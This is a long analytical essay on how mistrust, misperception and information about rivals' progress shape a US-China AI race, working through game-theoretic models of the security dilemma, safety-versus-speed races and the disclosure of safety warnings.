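Two countries can end up in a race because they mistrust each other, even if no bargain between them has failed. Each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, but neither has enough trust, so both keep racing. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, because the steps each side takes to feel safe frighten the other even when both would prefer peace. Neither has an offer to accept or refuse, so each acts on its guess about what the other will do.

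Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three ways in which that guess can go wrong. *Mistrust* is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities. American officials mistrust the Chinese government in this sense if they don't know whether it wants AI in order to dominate other states or to run its factories, even if they have an accurate record of everything it has done. *Misperception* is a wrong observation of what the rival did, as when a Chinese company builds a large data centre to serve ordinary customers and American analysts take it for a secret training site. *Misunderstanding* is uncertainty about what the rival has observed or how far it trusts you. If nobody in Beijing knows about the analysts' mistake and Washington tightens its chip controls a few months later, Chinese officials can't tell whether this is a reply to something or an unprovoked attack.

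The political scientist Robert Jervis's classic book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) uses "misperception" much more broadly than Acemoglu and Wolitzky do. He applies it to bias, errors of judgement and other systematic mistakes about a rival's intentions, most of which they would call mistrust. An official who reads a cautious Chinese policy document accurately, and still concludes that its authors want to rule the world, misperceives in Jervis's sense but not in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's. The two kinds of error need different remedies. Better satellite images might correct the mistake about the data centre, but they would do little to change the official's mind.

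### How much fear it takes

In the game of doves and hawks described earlier, mutual restraint pays each side 1, mutual racing pays 0, a lone hawk gets *g* (less than 1) and a lone dove gets −*l*. Let *μ* be the probability that a normal player gives to its rival being bad, and suppose that it expects a normal rival to hold back. Its average payoffs are:

- from holding back: (1 − *μ*) × 1 + *μ* × (−*l*)
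- from racing: (1 − *μ*) × *g* + *μ* × 0

Holding back is at least as good when (1 − *μ*)(1 − *g*) ≥ *μl*, which rearranges to:

*μ* ≤ (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *l*)

With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 2, the limit is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, so a player that would much rather cooperate will still race if it thinks the chance that its rival is bad is above one in five. Below that limit, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because mutual racing is still an equilibrium.

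Now suppose that one side understands the other better. A is certain that B is normal, but B puts the chance that A is bad at 0.3. Holding back gives B 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 on average, and racing gives it 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so B races. A knows that B has this doubt and expects it to race. A would then get −2 by holding back and 0 by racing, so it races too, even though it knows that B is normal. Both get 0 instead of the 1 they would each get if both held back.

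Peace depends on the larger of the two fears. Two rivals who each put the danger at 0.18 can stay at peace, but a pair with fears of 0 and 0.3 cannot, although their combined fear is lower. The harm comes from B's suspicion, not from its ignorance as such. An ill-informed B that put the danger at 0.1 would hold back, and a B that studied A closely might become more afraid. In this game, asymmetric understanding leads to a race when the side that knows less responds to its ignorance with suspicion.

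A's knowledge has some value, because if A had wrongly believed that B trusted it, A would have held back alone and got −2. But knowing B well can't produce peace unless A finds a way to change B's mind.

One way to avoid a race is for A to move first, where B can see it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also analyse a version of the game in which the players move in turn and the second mover sometimes mistakes restraint for racing. A bad player never holds back in this model, so B knows that A is normal if it sees restraint, and then holds back too. If B mistakes restraint for racing 10% of the time, A's average payoff from holding back is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, against 0 from racing. A therefore holds back, and B does too 90% of the time, even though the players and their beliefs are the same as before.

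The order of moves matters, however. If B has to go first and A responds in kind, B gets 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.6) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.11 from holding back, so it races. The less fearful side should therefore move first, much as a final offer is safer coming from the side that understands the other better. Moving first loses its advantage if mistakes are common. With these payoffs, it requires more trust than moving simultaneously once a rival misreads more than one in six acts of restraint. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suspect that misperception is more likely where activity is hard to observe, such as in cyber operations. Restraint in AI is probably easy to misperceive too, because it often consists of not doing a training run, which is hard for a rival to observe.

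The limit also depends on *l*, the amount a trusting player stands to lose. Cutting *l* from 2 to 1 raises the limit from 0.2 to 0.33, which is enough for B to hold back despite a fear of 0.3. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) makes the same argument informally. A state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to act at the first ambiguous sign of a threat, and can wait to see what the other side does. Jervis cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about how much the country stood to lose as well as about Russia. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Russian lead, while supporters thought that letting Russia build the bomb first would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

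### Why a build-up looks like aggression

Scholars often blamed arms spirals on psychological bias. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, asked whether they would also arise between unbiased states. In his model, each of two states is either greedy or seeks only security, and each may build up its arms before deciding whether to attack. Each also receives private intelligence about the other, which may be wrong, so neither knows the other's aims or how frightened the other is. Kydd found that a build-up makes the other side more fearful even when both states reason correctly from the evidence.

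A frightened state and a greedy one may both build, so the model has to include second-order beliefs, or beliefs about beliefs. To judge how likely it is that the rival is acting out of fear, an observer has to estimate how threatening its own side looks to the rival.

Suppose an analyst in Washington thinks there is a 5% chance that China is bent on domination. Such a China would certainly build up its military AI, whereas a peaceful China would do so only if it feared the United States. If the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a peaceful China would be afraid, news of a build-up raises the 5% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 10%. A colleague also starts from 5% but thinks anyone can see that the United States means no harm, so puts the chance of fear at only 5%. The same news raises the colleague's estimate to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05), or 51%. With the payoffs above, the analyst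 would still advise restraint and the colleague would advise racing. They have the same evidence about China and disagree only about how likely a peaceful China is to fear the United States.

Jervis gave a real example of the colleague's reasoning. At a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression. He said any country that objected should remember the Biblical line that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By this reasoning, a Soviet complaint would prove Soviet guilt. Jervis called this a failure of empathy and linked it to the failure to see that a rival may arm out of fear. He thought American officials had since learned better. By the mid-1970s, 36% of military officers surveyed considered Soviet motives primarily defensive.

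Empathy can also mislead. Because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War, British leaders in the 1930s were ready to see Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany led by such a man. So Jervis's point about second-order beliefs is only that someone who never considers that a rival's build-up might be innocent will read every build-up as a sign of hostile intent. He is not claiming that build-ups are usually innocent.

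Denials of hostile intent don't help much. Kydd gives the example of the German emperor, who told the *Daily Telegraph* that his navy was being built with Japan in mind. The interview made relations with Britain worse. Restraint is more persuasive, provided it carries some risk, as any credible signal must. Kydd also found that weak states, and states for which racing and war are costly, are the most likely to show restraint as a signal. A country short of advanced chips seems to fit that description, but its rival may attribute the restraint to the shortage.

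Very little doubt of this kind is needed to wreck cooperation, according to Acharya and Ramsay (2013) in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*. In their game, a military technology may or may not favour the attacker, and if it does, racing is always the better choice. One country measures the balance exactly and the other almost exactly. Even when the balance is comfortably safe and both know that mutual restraint would be best, they race in the only equilibrium. A country whose reading is barely safe worries that the other's reading came out dangerous, so it races. A country with a slightly safer reading knows that the other may be in that position, so it races too, and the same reasoning extends to every safer reading.

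The perfectly informed side can't restore cooperation, and Acharya and Ramsay found that letting the two countries talk first often changes nothing. Their result applies where a player must be well over half sure that its rival will show restraint before its own restraint is worthwhile (80% sure in the example with *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 2). No real government reasons through an endless chain of "they may think that we think", and Acharya and Ramsay offer the chain as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions. Their result helps show how fragile trust can be, but is less useful for predicting how often it will fail.

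### Whether fewer mistakes would mean less conflict

In later work, Kydd concluded that tragic spirals, conflicts between two sides that both wanted peace, should be a small share of all conflicts, and a smaller share as information improves. If he is right, there is a simple case for learning more about a rival, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that the case depends on whether the rivals meet repeatedly and on who finds out about mistakes.

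In the model, two players meet repeatedly and take turns moving first. If each player can see how the other read its move, misreadings do no lasting harm. A player who held back and knows that its rival saw an attack isn't surprised when the rival turns hostile. It keeps holding back until the rival reads it correctly, so two normal players are certain to reach peace eventually.

A more realistic assumption is that players can't see each other's mistakes. Suppose both are normal, each starts with a fear of 0.1, and each misreads restraint as racing 5% of the time, with the payoffs as before. A holds back in the first round, but B wrongly sees racing. B's fear that A is bad rises to 69%, so B races in the next round. A sees this but doesn't know why. B may have misread A's first move, A may be misreading B now, or B may be bad, so A's own fear rises to 53%. Being the first to hold back is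 worthwhile only while a player's fear is below about 30%, so A races too, which B takes as confirmation that A is bad. Neither ever holds back again, but one misperception has this effect only because A didn't understand what B thought it had seen.

This trap comes from a mistake at the start of the relationship, so it becomes rarer as mistakes do. Kydd's optimism fails in another version, in which each player knows only what its rival did the last time it moved first. Acemoglu and Wolitzky have in mind successive generations who inherit a quarrel without knowing how it began. A mistake sets off a conflict, which lasts until so many rounds have passed that an old mistake is a plausible explanation for it. A normal player then risks holding back, and the cycle starts again. Applying their formulas to the example gives these results:

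| Chance of misreading restraint | Rounds from one fresh start to the next | Share of rounds in which someone races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 16% |
| 1% | 26 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 253 | 12% |

Conflict barely falls when mistakes become fifty times rarer, because apparent hostility is then stronger evidence of a bad rival, so each conflict lasts longer. Conflict would fall towards zero only if the players' initial fear fell as well.

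How well the model fits the United States and China depends on how much governments forget. Intelligence agencies keep files, so perfect forgetting is too strong an assumption. But officials change every few years, and a new administration may know that relations are bad without knowing which incident soured them. Even so, the model suggests that better surveillance may not be enough. Telling a rival "we saw this and took it to mean that" could do more, because the rival would then know how its action had been read, even if the reading was mistaken. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think that international organisations may help keep the peace in this way.

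### Reassurance in the laboratory

Kydd proposed that rivals overcome mistrust in steps, cooperating first on something small and moving on to larger matters if that goes well. The first step has to matter enough that a hostile side would rather cheat at once than wait, but not so much that a peaceful side is afraid to try. Kydd proved that a step of the right size always exists, however little the two sides trust each other at the start. Offensive realists, who hold that states can never be sure of one another's intentions and must assume the worst, say that such reassurance hardly ever works.

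*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) reports an experiment with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University. In each game, a computer paired players at random and made each one "benign" or "hostile". Players knew their own type but only the odds that their partner was benign (one in three, one in two or two in three). Each pair played two rounds, and in each round both players chose whether to cooperate. Between rounds, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type and said how sure they were. In the second round, two benign players earned $1 each if both cooperated and 33 cents each if both defected. A benign player who cooperated with a defector got nothing, and one who defected against a cooperator got 67 cents. Hostile players earned the most by defecting against a cooperator. The first round used the same payoffs multiplied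 by a number between 0.2 and 2, which varied how much was at stake in the opening move.

Across 8,046 observations, the gestures worked roughly as Kydd had said. Hostile players often cooperated when little was at stake, so a small gesture was weak evidence that a player was benign. Fewer than 60% of the smallest gestures came from benign players, compared with nearly 85% of the largest, but benign players rarely risked making the largest ones. Pairs of benign players did best when the stakes were moderate.

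Theory predicted that benign pairs would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of odds and stakes, but cooperation peaked at just over 40% when averaged over the three levels of trust. It peaked at 54% where trust was highest. Where trust was lowest, 60% to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes. This contradicts Kydd's claim that initial mistrust needn't matter.

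Many players also gave up earnings by defecting in the first round. With high trust and a first round at 0.6 of full stakes, benign players who opened by cooperating earned 91 cents on average, and those who opened by defecting earned 65. When opening with cooperation was the rational choice, 43% still defected. These defectors gave less weight to a partner's cooperation. They also guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, against 79% for those who had cooperated, so their caution didn't come from judging partners more accurately.

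The subjects were students playing for a dollar, and Yoder and Haynes accept that experienced officials might behave more rationally. But officials would have a harder task. The students knew the exact odds, saw every move correctly and trusted each other equally, so the experiment involved no misperception or unequal knowledge. It suggests that a real A might have to make several gestures before a frightened B believed them.

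### What the Chinese military saw in AlphaGo

In March 2016 a program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean master of the board game Go, and in May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, the world's top player. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) describes the effect on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. PLA strategists, who had usually drawn lessons from other countries' wars, drew them from AlphaGo's victories, and the PLA held high-level seminars on the program. They concluded that AI could take on the kind of analysis that command in war requires, and some expected fighting to become too fast for human minds to follow.

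Design World describes DeepMind, the company that made AlphaGo, as a London-based firm that Google bought in 2014. Kania calls AlphaGo a high-profile demonstration of American AI and reports that the PLA saw in it a sign of what AI could do in war, but she doesn't report that anyone mistook this commercial project for the Pentagon's work. The Chinese officers observed the match correctly, so this wasn't misperception in the narrow sense. The match may have changed their estimate of a rival's capabilities, which is a matter of mistrust.

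The political effects were still large. Axios (2017), relaying a *New York Times* account, called the defeats China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, and linked them to the national AI plan in which China promised to lead the world by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing an AI race began with that same plan. Americans can therefore date the race from a Chinese plan for dominance, while Chinese people can date it from an American company's win over Ke Jie. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote the historian Richard English on the same habit in Northern Ireland, where each side dates the conflict from the other's first offence.

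Statements by Chinese military writers since then are consistent with both a greedy state and a frightened one. NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, reports that Chinese researchers think the PLA can overtake the American military by using AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese experts rate American military AI above their own, and that many worry about accidental escalation. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, reported that a senior scholar at a PLA institute had privately supported something like arms control for military AI, though he doubted that anyone could monitor it. An American reader who sees only the ambition to overtake will attribute the build-up to greed. The scholar's private remarks are consistent with fear, though they don't prove good intentions.

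### Whether China's leaders are racing to superhuman AI

American politicians commonly describe AI as a race with China, and some of them mean a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or to superintelligence beyond it. Specialists disagree about whether Beijing intends to compete in that race.

Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, argues that AGI defines the Communist Party's AI strategy and that the state now considers AGI attainable and necessary. Its evidence includes a declaration by Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, that AGI is certain and superintelligence is the ultimate goal. But the government doesn't necessarily share Wu's goal, or that of Liang Wenfeng at DeepSeek.

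Official documents are better evidence. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) describes as a central guide to policy through 2030, calls for exploring pathways to AGI. The Chinese term is ambiguous, because it can also mean "general-purpose AI". Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that this second reading was safe in 2017 but is much harder to defend now, since the new plan mentions general-purpose models separately. Scientists who want AGI have also gained a hearing with China's top leaders. In April 2025 one of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo, the Party's leading body, at a session chaired by Xi Jinping.

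The opposing case, that China isn't racing to build AGI, rests on government priorities and funding. Transformer notes that AI+, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and is mainly about spreading AI through the economy. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which it would need to do for a state AGI project on the American model. Zhipu, one of the Chinese laboratories that openly pursues AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of a shared race powerful but misleading. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, reports that an unnamed expert from a leading Chinese university said at an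 international meeting that AGI interests some people in China but doesn't drive Party policy. One academic's view is weak evidence by itself.

Kyle Chan took the sceptical view in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), saying that the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". In his view, they take AI very seriously and want it in every factory and hospital, but most of them don't treat general intelligence as a finishing line. David Edelman, a former White House official on the same programme, agreed that "race" oversimplifies, but said that racing is built into China's politics and economy, while in the United States it is used more to justify policies that people already wanted.

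Some Americans have an interest in claiming that China is racing to build AGI. Transformer relays a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Chinese scientists have incentives too. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that justify AGI research by presenting it as part of the government's programme for spreading AI. Official language may therefore conceal some ambition to build AGI, while company founders' talk of AGI may be marketing.

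Qian's more troubling argument is that both camps are looking for the wrong terms. American laboratories expect to reach AGI by having AI write the code for better AI. Many Chinese scientists expect to get there through robots that learn from the physical world, which takes longer and suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. Some Chinese groups do what Americans would call self-improvement without using the name. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that discovered more than a hundred new network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. An analyst who searches Chinese documents for "AGI" could miss both examples.

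Together, this evidence suggests that, as of mid-2026, China's leaders were curious about AGI and some of its companies were pursuing it in earnest, but the state had not started a crash programme. The lack of pooled computing power is the strongest evidence, because statements can easily overstate or understate ambitions. It isn't conclusive, since a government can change its mind quickly and private laboratories may get close to AGI without being told to.

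American beliefs can do harm even if they're wrong. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in the summer of 2025. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there pointed to the plan's opening statement, that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and said it made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Those people were in much the same position as A in the one-sided game, because they might know that their own side would prefer to hold back, but they could read in the plan that the other side expected a race.

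## When knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer or more dangerous

Wrong beliefs about a rival may help start a race, but in an early model of AI competition, accurate news of a rival's progress could also make the race more dangerous. The model, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), has several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each able to go faster by skimping on safety. Hostility between the teams could raise the risk of disaster, and so could information about each other's progress, because a team that knows a rival is right behind it has more reason to cut corners than a team that is only guessing.

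Their model assumes that the best-performing team always wins, but research is rarely that predictable. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. In this model, the race is safer when the states know each other's capabilities, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

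### A race with a price on safety

Each of the two states starts with a research capability *x*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*. This capability reflects things a state can't change quickly, such as its wealth. Each state then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which reduces its performance in the race to *x* − *s*.

The winner puts the technology to use. It works with probability *s*, the winner's own safety level, and otherwise a disaster ruins both states. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, a state gets 1 − *η*, where *η* stands for enmity and lies between 0 and 1. At *η* = 1, a state minds its rival's victory as much as a disaster. State 1 therefore expects:

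*s₁* × Pr(1 wins) + (1 − *η*) × *s₂* × Pr(2 wins)

A contest function turns performance into a chance of winning. A state that leads by *d* in performance wins with probability:

1/(1 + e^(−*md*))

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, each state has an even chance of winning, whatever the states do. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time at *m* = 1 and 99% of the time at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches certainty, and the model becomes the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the technology is a refinement of an existing one.

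More safety makes a victory worth more but less likely. When both capabilities are public and neither state is already at full safety, the two considerations balance for state 1 when:

*s₁* = (1 − *η*)*s₂* + 1/(*m* × Pr(2 wins))

A state that is likely to win therefore chooses more safety. Equal rivals each win half the time, so the formula reduces to *s* = 2/(*mη*). At *η* = 0.9, they choose full safety if *m* is 2 or less, because cutting corners would gain them too little. They choose *s* = 0.44 at *m* = 5 and *s* = 0.22 at *m* = 10.

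Solving the equations for unequal rivals, again with *η* = 0.9, gives these chances of disaster:

| Leader's advantage in capability | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 53% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% |

A more decisive race is much more dangerous for close rivals, but makes almost no difference once the leader is far ahead.

### What disclosure does

Suppose the states don't know how far apart they are, and then find out. If they are far apart, the leader can use its lead to improve safety, but if they are close, both cut safety to a minimum. Disclosure therefore lowers the risk in some races and raises it in others, and its overall effect depends on which change is larger on average.

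Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which each state knows both states' capabilities (the public case), only its own (the private case), or neither. With *μ* = 1.44 and *η* = 0.9, the public case is safer than the private one when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

When rivals' capabilities are public, the danger comes from near-ties, whereas when they are private and decisiveness is high, it comes from pairs of weak states, because a weak state cuts corners on safety in case its rival is stronger. If capabilities vary widely, near-ties are much more common than pairs of weak states. Luck changes this, because states that know they are closely matched quickly stop taking a small extra risk when they can't be sure of benefiting from it, while a state that doesn't know where its rival stands adjusts much less.

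The threshold of 6 shouldn't be applied to real races, because it depends on *μ*. When *m* is unlimited and capabilities range from 0 to 3, the formulas give a disaster risk of 27% with public knowledge and 13% with private knowledge. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, public knowledge is slightly safer, with a risk of 63% compared with 65% for private knowledge. The case against disclosure is therefore strongest when the race is decisive and possible capabilities vary widely.

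In this model, the risk is even lower when states don't know their own capability. With *μ* = 1.44 and unlimited *m*, the risk is 20% if neither state knows its own strength and 49% if each does. A state that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners would help. But real governments know something about their own laboratories, so Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this case as a lower bound on knowledge.

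Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found a similar benefit of ignorance with a simpler choice, in which each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence at a 15% risk of catastrophe. When it is less certain that anyone can build superintelligence, pausing is rational under a wider range of conditions. Both results concern ignorance of the technology, which knowing more about a rival wouldn't remove.

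Disclosing progress can also change the gap between rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two, but in their model learning a rival's capability never helps a state catch up. In AI, a paper detailed enough to prove a lead may also help rivals close it, which moves the race towards the dangerous near-tie. Such a paper may also attract more competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that beyond a critical number of firms, each races even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. News of a rival's progress is therefore safer when it doesn't reveal how the progress was achieved, for example when it is a test score.

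### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War cases. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The Soviet leadership knew he was bluffing, but the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the rush.

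Sputnik, launched in October 1957, has been cited as an example of disclosure that started a race. Each government knew that the other had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower had given the American one low priority. After the launch he sped it up, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals didn't race to match a programme whose progress they couldn't see.

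These cases fit the model only loosely. The missile case involved a costly build-up rather than neglected safety, and the space race was less dangerous than most technology races. Both cases also depend on one side knowing more than the other, which the model excludes.

Decisiveness rose during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and they raised spending enormously. In 1945 they went ahead with the Trinity test, although Edward Teller, one of the physicists, had worried that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was improbable.

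If AI follows the same path, openness about capabilities would do the most good early and could become harmful near the end. But nobody has measured *m* for AI, and states act on what they believe it to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerated talk of rapid, certain progress can make a race more dangerous by persuading governments that small leads will decide the outcome. Such talk would also weaken the case for disclosure.

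### When only one side is well informed

In all three situations that Emery-Xu and colleagues model, both states know the same kinds of things. The paper leaves voluntary disclosure and espionage to later work. So the model doesn't directly describe unequal understanding, but its payoffs can show what happens when one state is wrong.

Take a leader with a true advantage of 0.5, in a race with *m* = 10 and *η* = 0.9. The laggard knows the truth and knows what the leader believes. The leader chooses its safety level according to its own belief, and the laggard responds:

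| Leader's belief about its lead | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader wins | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (thinks the rival is level) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 98% | 78% |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.53 | 0.18 | 81% | 53% |
| 1 (thinks it is far ahead) | 0.99 | 0.42 | 32% | 40% |

A leader that overrates its rival gives up safety unnecessarily, and the risk is as high as if the two really were level. A leader that underrates its rival makes the world safer but probably loses the race. If the laggard mistakenly thinks it is level when it is 0.5 behind, the risk is 49%, close to the 53% when nobody is mistaken. So the leader's knowledge of the gap matters far more here than the laggard's.

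The calculation makes the extreme assumption that the mistaken side is certain of its false belief. It is still relevant to the Western habit of overrating Chinese AI, which Jeffrey Ding reported in 2019. If the United States leads and the race is decisive, American overestimates of China are the more dangerous kind of error, and better American knowledge of Chinese laboratories would improve safety more than better Chinese knowledge of American ones. American officials might still prefer to overrate China, because in the model this raises their chance of winning from 81% to 98%.

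The laggard's beliefs have little effect partly because only the winner's safety matters in the model. If both states run risky systems during the race, as both countries' AI companies do, the loser's carelessness is dangerous too. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this makes every version of the race more dangerous, because each state's caution lowers only its own chance of winning but protects both states. When neither state knows its strength, *μ* = 1.44 and *m* is unlimited, giving the loser's safety equal weight raises the risk from 20% to 56%.

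Other researchers doubt that a large gap calms the laggard. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) examines how a state's position in a race affects the risks it takes. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues used a model that unfolds over time and found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Roussel and colleagues describe a similar case, "Subversion", in which the frontrunner pauses out of fear of catastrophe and the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

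*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race, the opponent's behaviour and first-round momentum. These findings came from exploratory analysis rather than preregistered hypotheses, and players risked only their own losses. Still, proof that a rival is far ahead could make a hostile competitor that is behind reckless, so an American demonstration of superiority would not reliably calm a rival.

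Beliefs about how much a rival fears disaster also matter. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the states in their model differ in this fear, a state facing a less fearful rival cut its own safety. They had autocracies in mind as the less fearful states. By the same logic, the United States would cut its own safety if it believed, even wrongly, that Beijing doesn't care about AI accidents.

### Safety warnings as news of progress

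A laboratory can also reveal its progress by warning others of a danger. Haotian Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) begins with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. The warning helped defenders repair the software, but it also showed competitors what Anthropic could build. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "fear-based marketing". Ding, a finance researcher at Renmin University in Beijing, accepts that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans. However, OpenAI has reported that it began a targeted effort on a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

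In the model, laboratory A has run a safety test. It knows whether the test produced proof of a dangerous capability and whether its research has reached an advanced stage, but its competitor B knows neither. Proof of danger is more common in advanced projects. A can publish a warning, which proves only the danger, or stay silent. Defenders act on a warning, and B decides whether to speed up its research.

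Haotian Ding's worked example uses these values:

- Of the laboratories that have found proof of danger, 70% are advanced.
- A warning is worth 4 to A, less a reporting cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12.
- If B speeds up, A loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it isn't, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to protect.
- Speeding up costs B 6, half of which is the extra risk of rushing now that the danger is confirmed. It brings B 10 if A is advanced and nothing otherwise.

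B therefore speeds up only if it thinks A is at least 60% likely to be advanced. If every laboratory with proof were equally likely to warn, B would think A was 70% likely to be advanced after a warning, and would always speed up. But if B always sped up after a warning, an advanced laboratory would warn only if its reporting cost was below 1, while a less advanced one would warn at any cost below 3. Most warnings would then come from less advanced laboratories, so the likelihood that A was advanced would fall to 44% and B would have no reason to speed up.

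The only stable outcome is in between, where B speeds up after 60.61% of warnings. Among laboratories with proof of danger, 18% of the advanced ones warn and 28% of the others do. After a warning, the chance that A is advanced is therefore exactly 60%, which leaves B indifferent between speeding up and not. The advanced laboratories, whose findings the world might most want to hear about, stay silent more often.

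Paying laboratories more to report produces more warnings, but it also makes B speed up more often after each one. When the total value of a warning rises from 4 to 7, B always speeds up, and an accident is more likely than if nobody could issue warnings. Without outside rewards, warnings always lower the risk in this model, because A shares the harm from an accident and warns only if it expects the defenders' work to reduce the risk more than B's haste increases it.

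A confidential channel works much better. Suppose A can also report to defenders without B finding out, but the report reaches fewer of them and is worth 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced laboratory gives up 0.25 by reporting confidentially but avoids a loss of 3 whenever B would have sped up, so it prefers the confidential channel if B speeds up after more than 0.25/3, or 8.33%, of public warnings. If B sped up more often than that, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, only less advanced ones would warn publicly, and B would have no reason to speed up. B therefore speeds up after 8.33% of public warnings, down from 60.61%. More laboratories report their findings, and the warnings reduce accident risk by more than six times as much as they did without the channel.

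Advanced laboratories issue 60% of public warnings in both cases, so an observer who checked only what kind of laboratory was issuing warnings would miss that rewards increase pursuit and confidentiality reduces it.

This model comes closest to one-sided knowledge, because only A has secrets about its progress. If the United States has more to hide in its unreleased models, its laboratories are in A's position and Chinese ones in B's. The model treats the defenders who need the warning as separate from the competitor who might exploit it, but the officials in Beijing who would protect Chinese networks may talk to the companies that compete with Anthropic. A confidential warning between governments could therefore reach B. An official channel for reporting incidents would face the same problem.

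The result also depends on B still being able to catch up. Haotian Ding notes that if A's lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage B from investing. Similarly, in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the race is calmer when disclosure reveals that the rivals are far apart.

### Seeing that a rival has stopped

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) suggests why it also matters to notice when a rival has slowed down. Tan shows that if a catastrophe would ruin everyone, whoever caused it, its cost appears in the payoffs of both the side that deploys first and the side that waits. The cost therefore cancels out of the decision, and even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from racing to deploy. Tan reports that a different model, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, found that restraint can be stable if the cost of an AI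 disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. In that model, the players choose before the race begins, whereas Tan assumes that it is already under way and that the rival will speed up by default.

The disagreement is over whether one side's restraint changes what the other does. If a rival will deploy anyway, holding back doesn't prevent the catastrophe. But holding back can prevent a great deal of harm if the rival can see its competitor stop and would then stop too.

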